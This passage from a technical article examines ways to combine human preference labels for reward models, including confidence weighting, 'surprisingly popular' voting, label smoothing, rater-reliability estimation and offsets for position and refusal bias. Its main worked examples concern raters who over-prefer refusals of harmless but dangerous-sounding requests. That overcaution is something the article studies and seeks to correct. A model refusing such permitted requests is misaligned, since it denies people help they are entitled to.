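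It is also unclear how much of the reduction is an improvement. Both treatments remove some bias if position caused the surplus, but they remove real information about quality if Response 2 was often slightly better. Randomising the order would have avoided this problem without discarding any labels.

### When confident labels make things worse

Giving more weight to confident raters has a good theoretical basis. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes confidence weighting as the statistically optimal way to combine votes under quite general assumptions. If a rater's chance of being right is c, the best weight is log(c/(1 - c)). Two raters who are each 60 per cent sure of A have a combined weight of 0.81, while one who is 90 per cent sure of B has a weight of 2.20. B should therefore win, with an 80 per cent chance of being right.

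This calculation requires raters to make independent errors and to know how often they are right. The first condition fails when unsure raters share a lean, and the second fails when raters firmly hold a false belief.

Consider a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Raters give 60 unsure labels and 40 confident ones, and well-informed people would choose the refusal 20 per cent of the time. The developer counts each confident label three times:

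| Situation | Unsure labels for refusal | Confident labels for refusal | Overall, equal weights | Overall, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident raters are well informed | 65% | 20% | 47% | 35% |
| Confident raters are mostly wrong | 65% | 80% | 71% | 75% |
| The bias is the same at every confidence level | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Weighting helps in the top row, though the result is still well above 20 per cent. It increases the error in the middle row and has no effect in the bottom one. The developer cannot tell from the labels alone which row applies.

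The bottom row is plausible in safety work. A rater who thinks missing a harm is much worse than a false alarm may report high confidence in flagging an item that is probably safe. This rater is confident in the decision but not that the content is harmful, so the question should make clear which kind of confidence to report.

Anything that raises raters' confidence without improving their accuracy will also distort the weights. Earlier studies found that machine-suggested labels and long explanations can do this. A developer who weights by confidence could therefore strengthen a bias towards suggested labels or long answers.

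Raters also use confidence scales differently. Suppose two equally reliable raters judge the same number of pairs. One marks every preference as "much better" and chooses refusals 60 per cent of the time. The other marks every preference as "slightly better" and chooses refusals 40 per cent of the time. With equal weights, refusals get 50 per cent of the combined vote. If "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, refusals get 55 per cent.

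Kaufmann and colleagues solve this problem by comparing strength only within each rater's own labels. This creates another problem if some raters know much less than others, because the guesses a layperson doubts least then count as strong preferences.

Experiments outside AI suggest that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. In *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation*, people produced rankings for a NASA survival exercise. Weighting their rankings by confidence gave no better result than counting them equally, which the researchers attribute to confidence being a poor predictor of correct answers.

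*Design and evaluation of crowdsourcing platforms based on users' confidence judgments* proposes testing volunteers first, selecting them partly for accuracy and partly for how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and then weighting their votes. The paper suggests that people judge their own accuracy about equally well across subjects, so an existing test could measure this skill. That would need checking for raters, since someone who knows their limits on recipes may not recognise them on lung surgery.

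### Asking raters what others will say

Sometimes the majority is wrong and just as confident as the people who know the answer. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person what the right answer is and how many other people will give each answer. Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

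Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted. Weighting votes by confidence does not solve the problem, because people who say yes can be as confident as people who say no.

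The same method could increase the error on the surgery question. In the earlier hypothetical group of 100 laypeople, 15 know that the doctor is right, 25 firmly believe the model's answer and 60 are unsure. If the unsure people split evenly, the model's answer wins by 55 votes to 45. Counting each confident vote three times raises the model's share to 58 per cent, because more of the confident people are wrong than right.

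Now suppose everyone predicts what share of people will choose the model's answer. The 25 believers say 80 per cent because the answer seems obvious to them. The 15 who know better also say 80 per cent, because they expect others to be misled. The 60 unsure people say 50 per cent. The average prediction is 62 per cent, but the actual share is 55 per cent. The doctor's answer is therefore more popular than predicted, so this "surprisingly popular" answer wins.

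The result depends on the unsure people splitting evenly. If 70 per cent of them choose the model's answer because it sounds careful, its share rises to 67 per cent, which is above the predicted 62 per cent, so the method picks the wrong answer. The method can correct a bias that people expect in others, but it favours answers that benefit from a bias they don't expect. For example, raters might know that others prefer refusals, but not that others are drawn to cautious wording.

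The method also needs enough people who know the answer. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on predictions of who would win American football games, which nobody could know in advance. Surprisingly popular answers were right 51.4 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for a simple majority and 55.6 per cent for confidence weighting. The best method beat the worst by only nine games out of 216. Among the participants who knew most about football, surprisingly popular answers did slightly better than the other methods, at 60.2 per cent.

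For preference labels, the extra question would add work to every item, and it makes sense only when one response is actually better. If raters disagree because they have different values, there is no particular reason to treat the surprisingly popular response as the right one.

### Correcting for the bias itself

A developer can instead build a particular kind of error into the training model. Each correction needs different information in advance:

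| Correction | What the developer needs | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform label smoothing | The overall error rate | Random errors |
| One reliability score per rater | Rater codes, and raters who are mostly right | Careless or random raters |
| Item-dependent flipping | Features that predict mistakes, and a fairly accurate starting model | Errors concentrated on certain items |
| Balanced order | Control over the display before labelling starts | Position bias across the dataset |
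| Order offset | The recorded order, with enough variation in it | Position bias |
| Refusal offset | Trusted answers, and a record of which responses are refusals | A preference for refusals |

Uniform label smoothing is the simplest. It uses the soft-label loss with the same z for every label, such as 0.9 if the developer thinks that 10 per cent of labels are wrong. If a share q of the labels favours refusals and the assumed error rate is e, the reward model will fit a share of

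0.5 + (1 - 2e) × (q - 0.5)

With e = 0.1, a 55 per cent share for refusals becomes 54 per cent. As long as e is below one half, the share stays on the same side of 50 per cent, so smoothing cannot reverse a wrong majority. It makes the model less certain about every preference, correct or not.

A related method, robust DPO, tries to undo random errors instead of allowing for them. It divides the surplus over 50 per cent by (1 - 2e), where e is the error rate, while smoothing multiplies by the same factor. The same 55 per cent therefore becomes 56.3 per cent. This is the right correction if random mistakes have hidden a stronger preference, but if the surplus comes from a directional bias, it makes the bias larger. The developer also has to know the error rate beforehand, as *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

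Cao and colleagues estimate a reliability score for each rater instead. Let p be the language model's current estimate that the chosen response is better, and h the rater's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is then

p × h/(p × h + (1 - p) × (1 - h))

Training weights each label based on this probability, updates each rater's reliability to the average probability across their labels, and repeats. In the paper's tests, this improved the models' win rates by up to 7.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers from different models.

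The weakness is that the estimate p comes from a model trained on the same labels. Suppose most raters prefer refusals to harmless chemistry questions, and the model has learned to give the refusal a 70 per cent chance of being better. A chemist with an estimated reliability of 0.8 chooses the answer, and the formula gives that label a 63 per cent chance of being correct. A rater with the same estimated reliability who chooses the refusal gets 90 per cent. The chemist's estimated reliability falls in the next update. Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds each rater's true reliability, but only if the model's predictions already match the true preferences.

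A single score also cannot record which way a rater errs. CrowdBT, the older model in the tests by Bugakova and colleagues, therefore gives no weight to raters who always click one position. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes some newer models that similarly treat an unreliable rater's comparisons as nearly random and reduce their influence. This is acceptable for raters who ignore the content, but it also discounts the good judgements of someone who leans one way only when unsure.

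Xu and colleagues let the chance of an error vary between items. If e is the chance that the label on a particular pair has flipped, and p is the true probability of the recorded preference, then

P(recorded label) = (1 - e) × p + e × (1 - p)

Their method estimates e from features such as response length. A pair with e = 0 has its normal influence, a pair with e = 0.5 has none, and a pair with e above 0.5 pushes the training in the opposite direction. With 40 per cent of the UltraFeedback labels reversed, their model ranked 70.8 per cent of new pairs correctly. Uniform smoothing reached 53.9 per cent and robust DPO 47.7 per cent.

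This is a large improvement, but the simulated errors followed the same kind of formula that the method uses to find them. The method also depends on training the language model briefly before estimating the errors, on the grounds that models learn general patterns before noise. In one test, this warm-up raised accuracy from 85.0 to 98.6 per cent. A consistent preference for refusals is a general pattern, so a model could learn it during the warm-up.

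The features also don't include which response won. The method can therefore learn that labels on certain pairs are often wrong, but not that labels favouring refusals are wrong more often than labels favouring answers.

In the earlier example, an answer that should have won 57 per cent of the time won only 45 per cent because unsure raters favoured the refusal. If errors were equally likely in both directions, 83 per cent of the labels would have to be flipped to produce that result, whereas one-sided errors would produce it if just 22 per cent of the labels that should have favoured the answer went to the refusal.

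Position bias is easier to correct. The developer can balance the order of the responses or use the order offset described earlier, including it during training and leaving it out when scoring new responses.

Models that read both responses together can also learn a position bias of their own. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by adding to the training data a copy of each pair with the responses and the label reversed. Their main version scored 88.1 on RewardBench, and a version without the reversed copies scored 86.8. The copies stop the model from favouring a position, but they don't correct a label that the rater got wrong because of position.

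A refusal offset looks similar:

log-odds that A wins = rA - rB + c × f

where f is 1 if only A is a refusal, -1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. But a refusal is still a refusal wherever it appears on the screen. Adding c to the score of every refusal would produce exactly the same predictions as including the offset. More labels from the same raters cannot show whether refusals win because they are better or because raters are biased.

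Trusted answers can separate the two. Suppose raters choose the refusal for 55 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while experts choose it for 40 per cent of such requests. The difference in log-odds gives a c of about 0.61. With 2,000 rater labels and 200 expert labels, the margin of error would be about ±0.30. Fixing c at this value during training removes the raters' extra preference for refusals from the scores.

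The developer should estimate c separately for requests that really are dangerous. Raters may have no excess preference for refusals on those requests, and subtracting 0.61 would then teach the reward model to favour harmful answers. If the dataset records how sure raters were, the developer can also compare unsure and confident raters with the experts and apply a separate offset to each group.
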